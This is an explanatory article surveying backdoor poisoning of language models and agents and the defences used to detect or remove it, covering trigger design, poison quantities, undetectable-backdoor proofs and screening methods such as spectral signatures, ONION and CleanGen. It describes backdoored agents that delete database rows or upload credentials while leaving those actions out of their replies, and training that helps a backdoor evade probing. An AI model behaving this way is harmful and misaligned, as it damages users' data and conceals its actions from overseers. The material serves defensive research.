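# Backdoor Detection and Unlearning for Poisoned Language Models, and Their Use as Baselines for Agent Defences

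## How a language model is poisoned and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a circumstance such as the date. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to produce or do when the trigger appears. Poisoning means planting the rule, either through the model's training data or by directly changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Security researchers were poisoning deep-learning systems this way in 2017, before chatbots were connected to company files.

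Suppose an assistant turns plain English into database queries. When a user asks how many orders arrived in March, it counts them. When a user asks it to update a customer's address, it changes the address, then deletes rows from the same table. The word "update" is the trigger and the deletion is the payload. The word is so common in database work that it gives someone reading the request no reason for suspicion. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with this fault in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*.

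Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoor in terms of policies. A policy π takes what the model currently sees, the observation o, and gives a probability to each thing the model might do next. The attacker wants one set of weights that holds two policies, with the trigger t as the switch:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π(o) = π₀(o) otherwise.

Here π₀ is the normal policy, which does the user's task, and π† is the attacker's. Real backdoors only approximate this switch between policies. Microsoft, announcing a scanner for models with public weights, reported that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token (one of the word-pieces a model reads) is enough. Backdoors can also activate without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to upload the user's credentials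 when the system date was in 2026. The models still did so on up to 0.6% of requests with earlier dates.

A poisoned model's unwanted behaviour is encoded in its weights, so it isn't malware in the usual sense. Ordinary security scanners look for code hidden in a model file that runs when someone loads it, and a poisoned model contains no such code.

### From text to action

The database assistant is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with software that carries out its requests. Each turn of the loop has a thought, an action and an observation. Suppose a user asks the assistant to change the address of customer 412. The model first writes a thought, here that it needs to find that customer's row. It then writes an action, usually a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case the tool is the database and the input is a query. The software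 runs the query and returns the result as the observation. The model continues from everything written so far until it has finished the task, and then replies to the user.

A backdoored chatbot produces bad text, which does harm only if someone reads and believes it. In an agent, the bad text is a command that the program runs. The trigger may also be in a file or web page that the agent opens, not just in the user's request.

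The agent's reply doesn't reveal the malicious call either. In the *SilentCall* experiments, when the model made the malicious upload call, it also made the legitimate call in 95 to 97% of cases. Under the most predictable output setting, no reply mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same upload and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The poisoned models' training conversations contained replies that left the upload out, and the models were not rewarded for silence.

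### Routes into the model

Pretraining is the stage most open to poisoning. It is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. An outsider can publish web pages, but developers filter what they collect, so those pages may not reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted through website comment forms has a 0.13% chance of reaching one.

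Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data to fit the model to a job. Developers often get that data from contractors or public repositories, and an attacker can pose as a supplier. Agents can also be poisoned indirectly, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning. Many developers run a strong "teacher" model on websites or with tools, then train a cheaper model on the records. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can hide instructions in it. The teacher follows them, and the record of this enters the training set. On τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the cheaper model followed the hidden instructions 17% of the time before training on such records and 100% of the time after.

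An attacker can also publish a poisoned checkpoint, a saved set of weights that anyone can download, without interfering with anyone else's training. Further training by whoever downloads it does not reliably remove the backdoor.

The smallest poisoned object is an adapter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. People therefore share adapters as small files and merge them into models they already have. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapter distribution as a separate type of attack, because the attacker doesn't need access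 to the victim's training and only needs the victim to download the adapter.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark score is an average over test questions, so if a share q of the questions contains the trigger, a backdoor can lower the score by at most q, even if it ruins every triggered answer. q is usually zero when the test's designers never thought of the trigger. A triggered question may also pass. For example, the database assistant does update the address, so a scorer that checks only the address will mark the task as done.

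Poisoned models can score about as well as unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models with 4 billion parameters (weights) on five such benchmarks. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. Across 18 benchmarks, Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 points of the original. Their 4-billion-parameter models lost about six points, but that is weak evidence of poisoning because harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores.

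Training on poisoned data can raise an agent's task success, so choosing between agents by that score can favour the backdoored one. In the environment-poisoning experiment on τ-Bench, task success rose from about 23% to 44% because most of the training records were good examples of the task.

### How much poison is enough

Earlier work on pretraining measured poison as a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Large models seem safer by that measure, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most outsiders could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The backdoor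 was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted it as working if perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose by 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which had seen more than twenty times as much clean text. This difference had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect.

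So a defender cannot rely on a large clean corpus to dilute the poison. A filter should also be judged by the number of poisoned documents it leaves behind rather than the percentage it removes. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, and 250 were enough in these experiments. At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages for 250 documents to survive, which is feasible with automated posting.

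It is much less certain how far the number 250 itself generalises. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is a simple payload and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive realistic later training and whether it takes more poison to cause harmful agent actions.

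Later experiments on agents support the principle but give quite different numbers. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a tool-using agent, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced the payload in about 1% of tasks and 100 produced it in 97%. Pallakonda and colleagues varied poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 were 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given payload and training method therefore stays roughly constant as the clean data grows, but it differs between attacks.

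Adding clean data as a precaution can make a backdoor harder to notice, because the model learns from it when not to misbehave. In the same 161 runs, where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors misfired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. Where poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 misfired that rarely.

Pretraining poison that must survive into a finished agent seems much harder to plant with only a few documents. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and then trained the model on clean data to be a command-line agent. The agent issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%,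 so the exact value means little. The rate reached 92.7% when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was one that occurs naturally in file paths. All the runs used the same amount of text, so the results don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They still make it unsafe to assume that 250 documents are enough to plant a working backdoor in an agent.

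### Keeping score

Tests of defences often use four measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, though some studies count an attack as successful only if the payload also gets past the defence. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Utility is how well the model still does its ordinary work.

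Suppose testers send the database assistant 1,000 clean requests and 1,000 that contain "update". With no defence it completes 870 of the clean tasks and deletes rows on 980 of the triggered ones. Now add a detector that inspects each request's actions before they run. It stops 882 of the 980 deletions and lets 98 through. It also blocks 50 clean requests, 45 of which the assistant would have completed. As an alternative, the testers retrain the model to remove the backdoor; the new version deletes rows on 100 triggered requests and completes 800 clean tasks. (The figures are invented.)

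| | ASR | TPR | FPR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | none | none | 87% |
| Detector | 9.8% | 882 of 980 = 90% | 50 of 1,000 = 5% | 82.5% |
| Removal | 10% | none | none | 80% |

A detector with a 5% FPR can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when triggers are rare. Half the test requests carry the trigger, but if only one in 10,000 did, a million requests would produce about 88 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones. The effect of a 5% FPR also depends on whether the detector judges whole requests or single actions. If it judged single actions and wrongly flagged 5% of them independently, a harmless task of ten actions would raise at least one alarm 40% of the time.

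Published figures with the same label often count different things. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent performs the malicious action, while Li, Liang and colleagues count how often malicious behaviour evades detection. Hu and colleagues allow 32 attempts per prompt in their headline figures, so a payload with a 1% chance on each independent attempt would score 27%. *SilentCall* uses "false positive rate" in one place for a monitor's false alarms and in another for the model's misfires on untriggered requests, which are a property of the backdoor rather than of any defence.

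Detection and removal need different columns because they affect the model differently. A detector can leave the weights, and therefore the backdoor, unchanged. Its drawbacks are that people have to handle its alarms and users have harmless requests blocked. Removal changes the weights, and the model then runs unmonitored. There are no alarms to count as true or false, and the drawback to measure is lost utility.

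A table that compares detectors with defences that alter the model can mislead. Li and colleagues list a false positive rate of 0% for pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights in the hope of removing the backdoor, and between 5% and 10% for their own detector on the database task. Pruning scores 0% because it never flags anything, and the database attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time against it. Any damage from pruning would show up as lower task success, but the comparison reports task success for each agent, not for each defence.

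## What the attacker controls and what the defender can inspect

Pruning requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet never receives, while a monitor on tool calls requires only the calls. Whether either defence can help also depends on what the attacker corrupted, since a scan of the weights finds nothing if the attacker never changed them.

### The attacker's position

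An attacker who contributes training data controls only some of the training examples. The weights become poisoned only when the developer trains on those examples, so the developer can look for the backdoor in both the data and the finished model. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues report that most published attacks assume an attacker in this position. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service is in much the same position, because the customer uploads the data and the provider hosts the poisoned weights.

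A contributor needs little inside knowledge to poison an agent. According to Boisvert and colleagues, the attacker has to know how the agent's software formats observations and which actions it accepts, because the software would reject a malicious call in the wrong format. The attacker doesn't need the weights or the details of the training run.

In environment poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the websites or tools that the teacher model uses. The teacher's weights stay clean, so scanning them finds no backdoor, and the defender has to check the records of the teacher's interactions or the student model trained on them. The trigger can also reappear without further effort from the attacker when the trained agent returns to the same page or tool.

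A publisher controls the training data, the training procedure and any reward used in it. A publisher can also edit the weights directly instead of training, and Li and colleagues describe a way to do this with about 15 examples. The user receives the poisoned weights, usually without the training data. Li and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model or quantizes it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. A scan of the downloaded file could therefore miss a backdoor that a scan of the fine-tuned or quantized model would find. Researchers have tested the backdoors that fine-tuning activates only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

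A malicious adapter supplier controls only the adapter, which is a small correction to the base model's weights. The poisoned weights are in a separate file, so if the base model is clean, deleting that file removes the backdoor. Once the user has merged the adapter into the model, they can discard the poisoned weights only if they kept a copy of the original ones.

Finally, the attacker may write to an agent's memory or document store. Many agents save notes between sessions or look up documents, and the software pastes the retrieved text into the model's input. Planting text there doesn't change the model's weights, so the defender has nothing to scan or repair in the model and must instead find and delete the planted entry. This isn't strictly a backdoor, because the model has learned nothing, but it can look the same from outside. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses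 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack that planted memory entries using only ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

Chu divides an agent into seven layers, with the model and its memory in different ones, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is true of a weight scanner, which cannot detect a poisoned memory. The argument applies less well to an attack that starts in memory and ends in a malicious tool call, because that attack spans more than one layer and a monitor on tool calls could detect it.

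### The defender's holdings

Li and colleagues rank defenders by access. Those with the most access have the model's full weights. Others have only an adapter's weights, the probabilities that the model gives to each possible output token, or the final text. Weaker access is easier to get but usually lets the defender do less. Whoever runs an agent can also log its tool calls, even when the model is on someone else's servers.

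A defender who has the model may not have its training data, which often only the developer has. Some methods need both, because they examine the internal activity that each training example produces in the model. Many also need clean examples of the behaviour that the defender wants to keep.

A trusted reference model is hard to get. The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model, but harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference between the two is weak evidence of a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues instead trained a benign model from the same base with the suspect's training recipe, then compared the two sets of weights. They consider this feasible for a site that hosts models but not for ordinary users. It also depends on the publisher having described the recipe honestly.

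The table matches families of defence to what the defender has. An attacker position counts as covered if the defence examines or changes something that an attacker in that position corrupts or causes, even if the defence fails.

| Family of defence | What the defender needs | Attacker positions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Training data | Data contributor, website or tool controller |
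| Screening training examples by internal activity | Training data and the weights of a model that can process it | Data contributor, website or tool controller |
| Screening live requests | Incoming text, sometimes output probabilities or weights | All five, if it also screens retrieved pages and memory |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, usually some idea of the payload | All except memory writer |
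| High-temperature probing | Weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | All except memory writer |
| Comparison with a reference | Weights, a clean base model, the training recipe | All except memory writer |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Weights and clean examples | All except memory writer |
| Pruning | Weights and clean examples | All except memory writer |
| Repairing representations | Weights and examples of wanted or unwanted behaviour | All except memory writer |
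| Unlearning | Weights, plus the trigger or examples of the payload | All except memory writer |
| Checking plans and tool calls | The agent's text and tool calls | All five |

The two families of defences that screen training data do not work against a publisher who keeps the data private. Checking tool calls covers the most cases and requires the least access, but it happens only once the agent is already trying to do the harm.

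### What defences take for granted

Many defences assume a short, fixed trigger, such as one odd word, which the defender can find and block. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead describes a backdoor by its verifier, the rule that determines whether an input counts as a trigger. A rule such as "the sentence has this grammatical form" admits any number of triggers, so the defender cannot block them one by one. Kaneko planted three published backdoors of this kind, triggered by a grammatical template, a writing style and a pattern of word choice, in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the backdoors produced the payload on 76 to 89% of triggered inputs that were not in the training data.

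Trigger inversion also needs more examples as the rule gets more complicated. In another experiment, Kaneko's backdoor activated only when k particular strings all appeared in the input. Kaneko used an existing inversion method to generate likely triggers, labelled them with the backdoored model's responses, and trained a second model on those labels to recognise the rule. With one or two strings, this worked as well as training on the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

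The defender in that experiment had a further advantage, because the payload was always the same sentence and the inversion method searched for inputs that made that sentence likely. Outside the laboratory, a defender rarely knows the payload, and an agent's payload need not be fixed text. The database assistant from the previous section would delete different rows with a different query each time. Yet even tests on agents often keep the payload constant. Pallakonda and colleagues used a single upload command throughout, and they caution that their monitor's detection rate measures how consistently it catches that one command.

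Removal methods assume that the clean examples resemble the model's real work. If the defender retrains the database assistant on general conversation, none of the examples shows a correct address update, so nothing in them contradicts the rule that deletes rows. Methods that use examples of harmful behaviour have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or backfire when the defender's idea of harm doesn't match the attacker's payload. For example, training a model to refuse questions about weapons doesn't train it to stop deleting rows.

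Defences also tend to assume that the attacker doesn't know about them. An adaptive attacker can look for the signal that a defence relies on and train the model not to produce it. For example, high-temperature probing makes the model's word choices more random and checks whether the payload appears without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues gave one poisoned model extra training with a reward that penalised such misfires. At one high-temperature setting, its misfire rate was 0.66%, against 1.28% for the model without the extra training. Both figures varied by about half a percentage point between runs, so this is weak evidence that such training helps the attacker.

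### When the attacker runs the whole training process

A publisher can repeat that kind of adjustment as often as needed before release, against every scanner whose code is public. The publisher also decides what the defender receives, so the training data may be missing or doctored, the stated training procedure may be false, and the base model offered as a reference may carry the same backdoor.

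A model's publisher can also plant a backdoor in ways that someone who only contributes data can't, such as writing the rule directly into the weights or tampering with the random numbers that training starts from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some models, backdoors planted in these ways can evade every efficient test.

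Their example is a bank that pays a provider to train a classifier for loan applications. The provider wants to sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval. Honest training produces a classifier h, which labels each input −1 or 1. Malicious training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h, where "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

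If the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, the provider can backdoor any classifier without the bank detecting it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The provider adds a circuit that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and controls the output when it finds one. Testers can't find such an input by chance because they would have to forge a signature. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone with the weights can easily find the circuit by inspection. Finding it doesn't reveal a working trigger, however.

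The stronger theorem allows the bank to read every weight and all the training data. It covers a narrow class of models with one hidden layer of random features. One version has the form

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn takes the sign of the sum and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Honest training draws each vector gᵢ at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, leaves it fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker does the same, except that the random draw is rigged so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half for every i. Adding the key to x then shifts the angle inside each cosine by half a turn, apart from full turns that make no difference. Since cos(z + π) = −cos(z), every term changes sign and so does the classification.

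To detect this, the bank would have to distinguish the rigged vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can do so, because such an algorithm would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. Confirming that the provider ran the agreed code on the agreed data wouldn't help the bank unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

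In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor using only standard Python libraries, in a model with 64 inputs and 1,200 features. After they adjusted one parameter, the real key flipped at least 99.8% of classifications, while a random key flipped about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical checks on the weights and outputs found no difference from a clean model. But these checks cover only a small part of the efficient tests a defender could run, and the theoretical guarantee holds only as the dimensions grow. Collins and colleagues don't claim that a model this small is secure against a serious attempt at detection.

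### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for language models

The proof needs weights that come from a known random distribution, so that there is a definite "clean" version to imitate. A language model has many layers, and training changes them all. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. The proof's trigger is a small vector added to a numerical input, which has no obvious equivalent for a sentence made of discrete tokens. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature version of the backdoor, which is visible in the weights, survives further training, but they did not show the same for this version.

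Later work has extended the result, but not to ordinary language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves undetectability for some deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix. Eggen and colleagues put a related backdoor into modern image classifiers, where it survived five defences. They conjecture that it is undetectable but have no proof. One construction for language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues judge this construction far from practical, and even its clean models have to contain obfuscated circuits. Another construction builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that nobody without the key can elicit the payload. According to Eggen and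 colleagues, it doesn't make the poisoned model indistinguishable from a clean one.

If Kaneko's proof is right, ordinary data poisoning can't provide this kind of cryptographic protection. When an attacker plants a rule only by training a model on examples labelled as triggered or not, the trained model sorts new inputs by that rule. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning the rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker can't plant a rule by training on labelled examples if the rule is too hard to learn from them.

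Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position, and the attacker's and defender's models both learned it, with accuracies of 85 to 94%. Another rule mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, and both models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The result is of limited practical use to defenders, because they need representative examples of triggered inputs, and a defender who only suspects a backdoor has no such examples. Recovering the rule is also a different task from finding out whether a backdoor exists.

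Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem applies to judging a model in advance, which a defender may not have to do. One alternative they analyse is adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change.

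Alternatively, the defender can wait for a suspicious input and judge it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker may alter a function in any way, provided that it changes on at most a share ε of inputs and that the attack method works for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

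With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. With realistic computing power, the defender can still win if functions of that type are efficiently learnable from examples. But for general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient check, even when the defender has the trigger. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so the result for efficiently learnable functions guarantees nothing for language models. However, the proof constructs its backdoors by obfuscation and doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

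## Screening training data and live requests

A defender can screen individual training examples, requests and answers without determining whether the whole model is poisoned. Before training, the defender can delete suspicious examples so that the model never learns the backdoor. While the model is in use, the defender can block a suspicious request or stop a suspicious answer. Both methods require poisoned items to differ measurably from ordinary ones, and the attacker partly controls how large that difference is.

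### Poisoned training examples

Suppose the database assistant's training data contains thousands of address changes, and a few hundred of them end in a deletion. Two methods from 2018 search for such examples by examining how a trained model processes them. Both were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs under labels such as "bird" or "cat". The last layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the model uses to pick a label. If an attacker puts a mark on pictures of planes and labels them "bird", the model has to use the mark to reach that label, so the poisoned "birds" tend to have different representations from the real ones.

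In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the suspect data and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for each example. For each label, they compressed each record to ten numbers and split the examples into two groups with k-means. This algorithm picks two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one, adjusting the centres until the groups stop changing.

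k-means returns two groups even when every example is clean, so the defender still has to find out whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test in these experiments was to retrain the model without one group and have the new model classify it. If the new model mostly gives the group a different label from the one in the data, the group is probably poisoned. Comparing the sizes of the groups is cheaper. Clean examples split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poison nearly always ended up apart from the clean data.

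In a test on text, Chen and colleagues added a made-up word to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of all the reviews labelled negative. Clustering found them all and flagged no clean reviews. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the made-up word, "good" and "fun", which would have looked odd to anyone checking negative reviews.

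Spectral signatures give each example a score instead of putting it in a group. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a model on the suspect data and take one label at a time. Let R(xᵢ) be the representation of example xᵢ, and let R̄ be the average over all examples with that label. The differences R(xᵢ) − R̄ form the rows of a matrix. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the representations vary most. The outlier score is an example's squared distance from the average along that direction:

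τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Poisoned examples that all lie to one side of the clean ones add variation in that direction, so v tends to point towards them. If the defender expects at most n poisoned examples, they delete the 1.5n examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label. In the reported case where the most poison remained, 57 of 250 poisoned images were not deleted. The attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a model trained without poison. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't drop.

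The method needs enough poison for the batch to stand out. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples under one label, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poisoned ones. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that v separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data when

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For the proof to guarantee detection, the two averages must be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 1,900σ apart at 0.00016%, the share of training data that 250 documents made up for Souly and colleagues' largest model. Detection may still succeed at smaller distances. Clustering can also fail when there is very little poison, because k-means can fit the data better by splitting the clean examples in two. Chen and colleagues tested it only where poison made up roughly a tenth or more of a label's examples.

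An attacker could also try to make the poison resemble clean data. Chen and colleagues argue that this is difficult for someone who only contributes examples, because the examples would have to produce activity like that of clean data whatever network design and training settings the developer chose. They saw no obvious way around their method but called for further work. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. In tests with 100 poisoned images each, spectral signatures flagged 135 images per test but caught none of the poisoned ones in most tests and almost half in one, because the poisoned and clean representations overlapped too much.

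Even a single-pixel trigger makes poisoned CIFAR-10 images hard to separate from clean ones, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). But Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from CIFAR-10, so the outcome also depends on the details of the attack and on the statistic used to separate the images.

Language models add two problems. Their training examples usually have no small set of labels, so the defender has to decide which ones to compare with each other, such as all requests that change an address. The defender also has to train a model on the suspect data before screening it, which is practical for fine-tuning but takes a great deal of compute for pretraining. Spectral signatures are easier to apply to models that classify code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack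 succeeded on all triggered inputs even with only 1% of the data poisoned. At that poisoning rate, the condition above requires a distance of about 24σ.

### Odd words and stubborn answers

A defender without the training data can look for the trigger in each request. ONION, a defence from 2021, searches for words that don't fit their sentence. It measures fit by perplexity, which it computes with GPT-2, a small language model. If p(wᵢ) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to word i after reading the words before it, then a text of n words has

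perplexity = (p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(wₙ))^(−1/n).

If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity is 20, and improbable words raise it. ONION deletes each word in turn and calculates

suspicion score of word i = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without word i.

Take the request "How many orders arrived cf in March", where "cf" is the trigger. Suppose that without "cf" each of the six words has a probability of 1 in 20, so the perplexity is 20. With "cf" in place, "cf" itself has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the next word, "in", drops to 1 in 200 because it follows something strange. The perplexity of the full request is then about 94, which gives "cf" a score of 74. If ONION deletes "arrived" instead, the rare token makes up more of a shorter sentence and the perplexity rises to about 121. The score of "arrived" is therefore negative. With a threshold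 of 50, ONION removes "cf" and passes the rest to the model. (The probabilities are invented.)

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, report that in ONION's original tests, it cut attack success by more than 40% on average across five attacks and lowered accuracy by about 1%. Those tests used text classifiers much smaller than today's language models.

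ONION fails when the trigger fits its sentence. If the trigger is "update", for example, deleting it from "Please update the address of customer 412" makes the sentence less natural. Triggers based on grammatical patterns or writing styles have no single odd word to delete. Hasan and Hossain also describe an attack that defeated ONION, in which the backdoor activated only when several trigger words were all present in different parts of the prompt. IMBERT, a defence from 2023, removes the words that most influence a classifier's prediction, whether or not they look odd. It failed against the same attack and against grammatical triggers.

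Perturbation tests change the request and check whether the answer changes too. STRIP (2019) makes many copies of an input and mixes each with a different clean input. The predictions for an ordinary input vary from copy to copy, but if the input contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the model keeps predicting the attacker's label with high confidence. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of label k, and flags inputs whose average entropy across the copies is unusually low.

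RAP, from 2021, tests a text by adding one rare word to it. The defender chooses the word and adjusts its embedding beforehand so that adding it to clean text lowers the probability of the protected label. If the text contains the attacker's trigger, that probability falls much less, and RAP flags the text.

Both tests suit classifiers, which assign a probability to each of a few labels. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a change in wording is weak evidence about whether a request contains a trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that running a large model several times per request is slow, and that RAP needs access to the model's weights and all its output probabilities. An attacker can evade STRIP with a trigger that the mixing destroys, such as a grammatical pattern, because the model then responds to the triggered input as it would to any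 other.

Rephrasing is meant to destroy the trigger without finding it. A second model rewrites each request in other words, and the suspect model receives only the new version. This will probably remove a meaningless token like "cf" and may remove a distinctive grammatical pattern, but a trigger that depends on meaning should survive, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rephrasing can even introduce a trigger. If a user asks the database assistant to change an address, the rewriting model may well use the trigger word "update". A paraphrase can also disrupt ordinary requests by altering a file name or number that the task depends on.

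### Unusual confidence in the output

Screening the output avoids the need to recognise the trigger. CleanGen, a defence from 2024, runs a second language model as a reference alongside the suspect one. For each token the suspect model is about to write, CleanGen compares the probabilities the two models give it. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. Suppose a customer's address has just changed, and the assistant gives the first token of a deletion query a probability of 0.98, while the reference model gives it 0.0001. CleanGen would replace that token, and the answer would continue from the replacement.

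The reference model must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model and must not share its backdoor. An unrelated backdoor in the reference model would do less damage, because it wouldn't make the same payload more probable. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested CleanGen in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, using backdoors that made a model refuse requests or answer negatively. Without a defence, the backdoors worked almost every time. CleanGen reduced the average attack success rate to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B and 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B.

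A payload is harder to catch token by token when the reference model also assigns it a high probability. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B to give slanted answers about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. For backdoors that depended on particular trigger words, CleanGen reduced the bias to nearly the original model's level. That isn't a severe test, since those backdoors had raised average negativity only from 0.13 to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Das and colleagues conclude that the two defences they tried can suppress such backdoors, but either substantially reduce utility or require a lot of computation.

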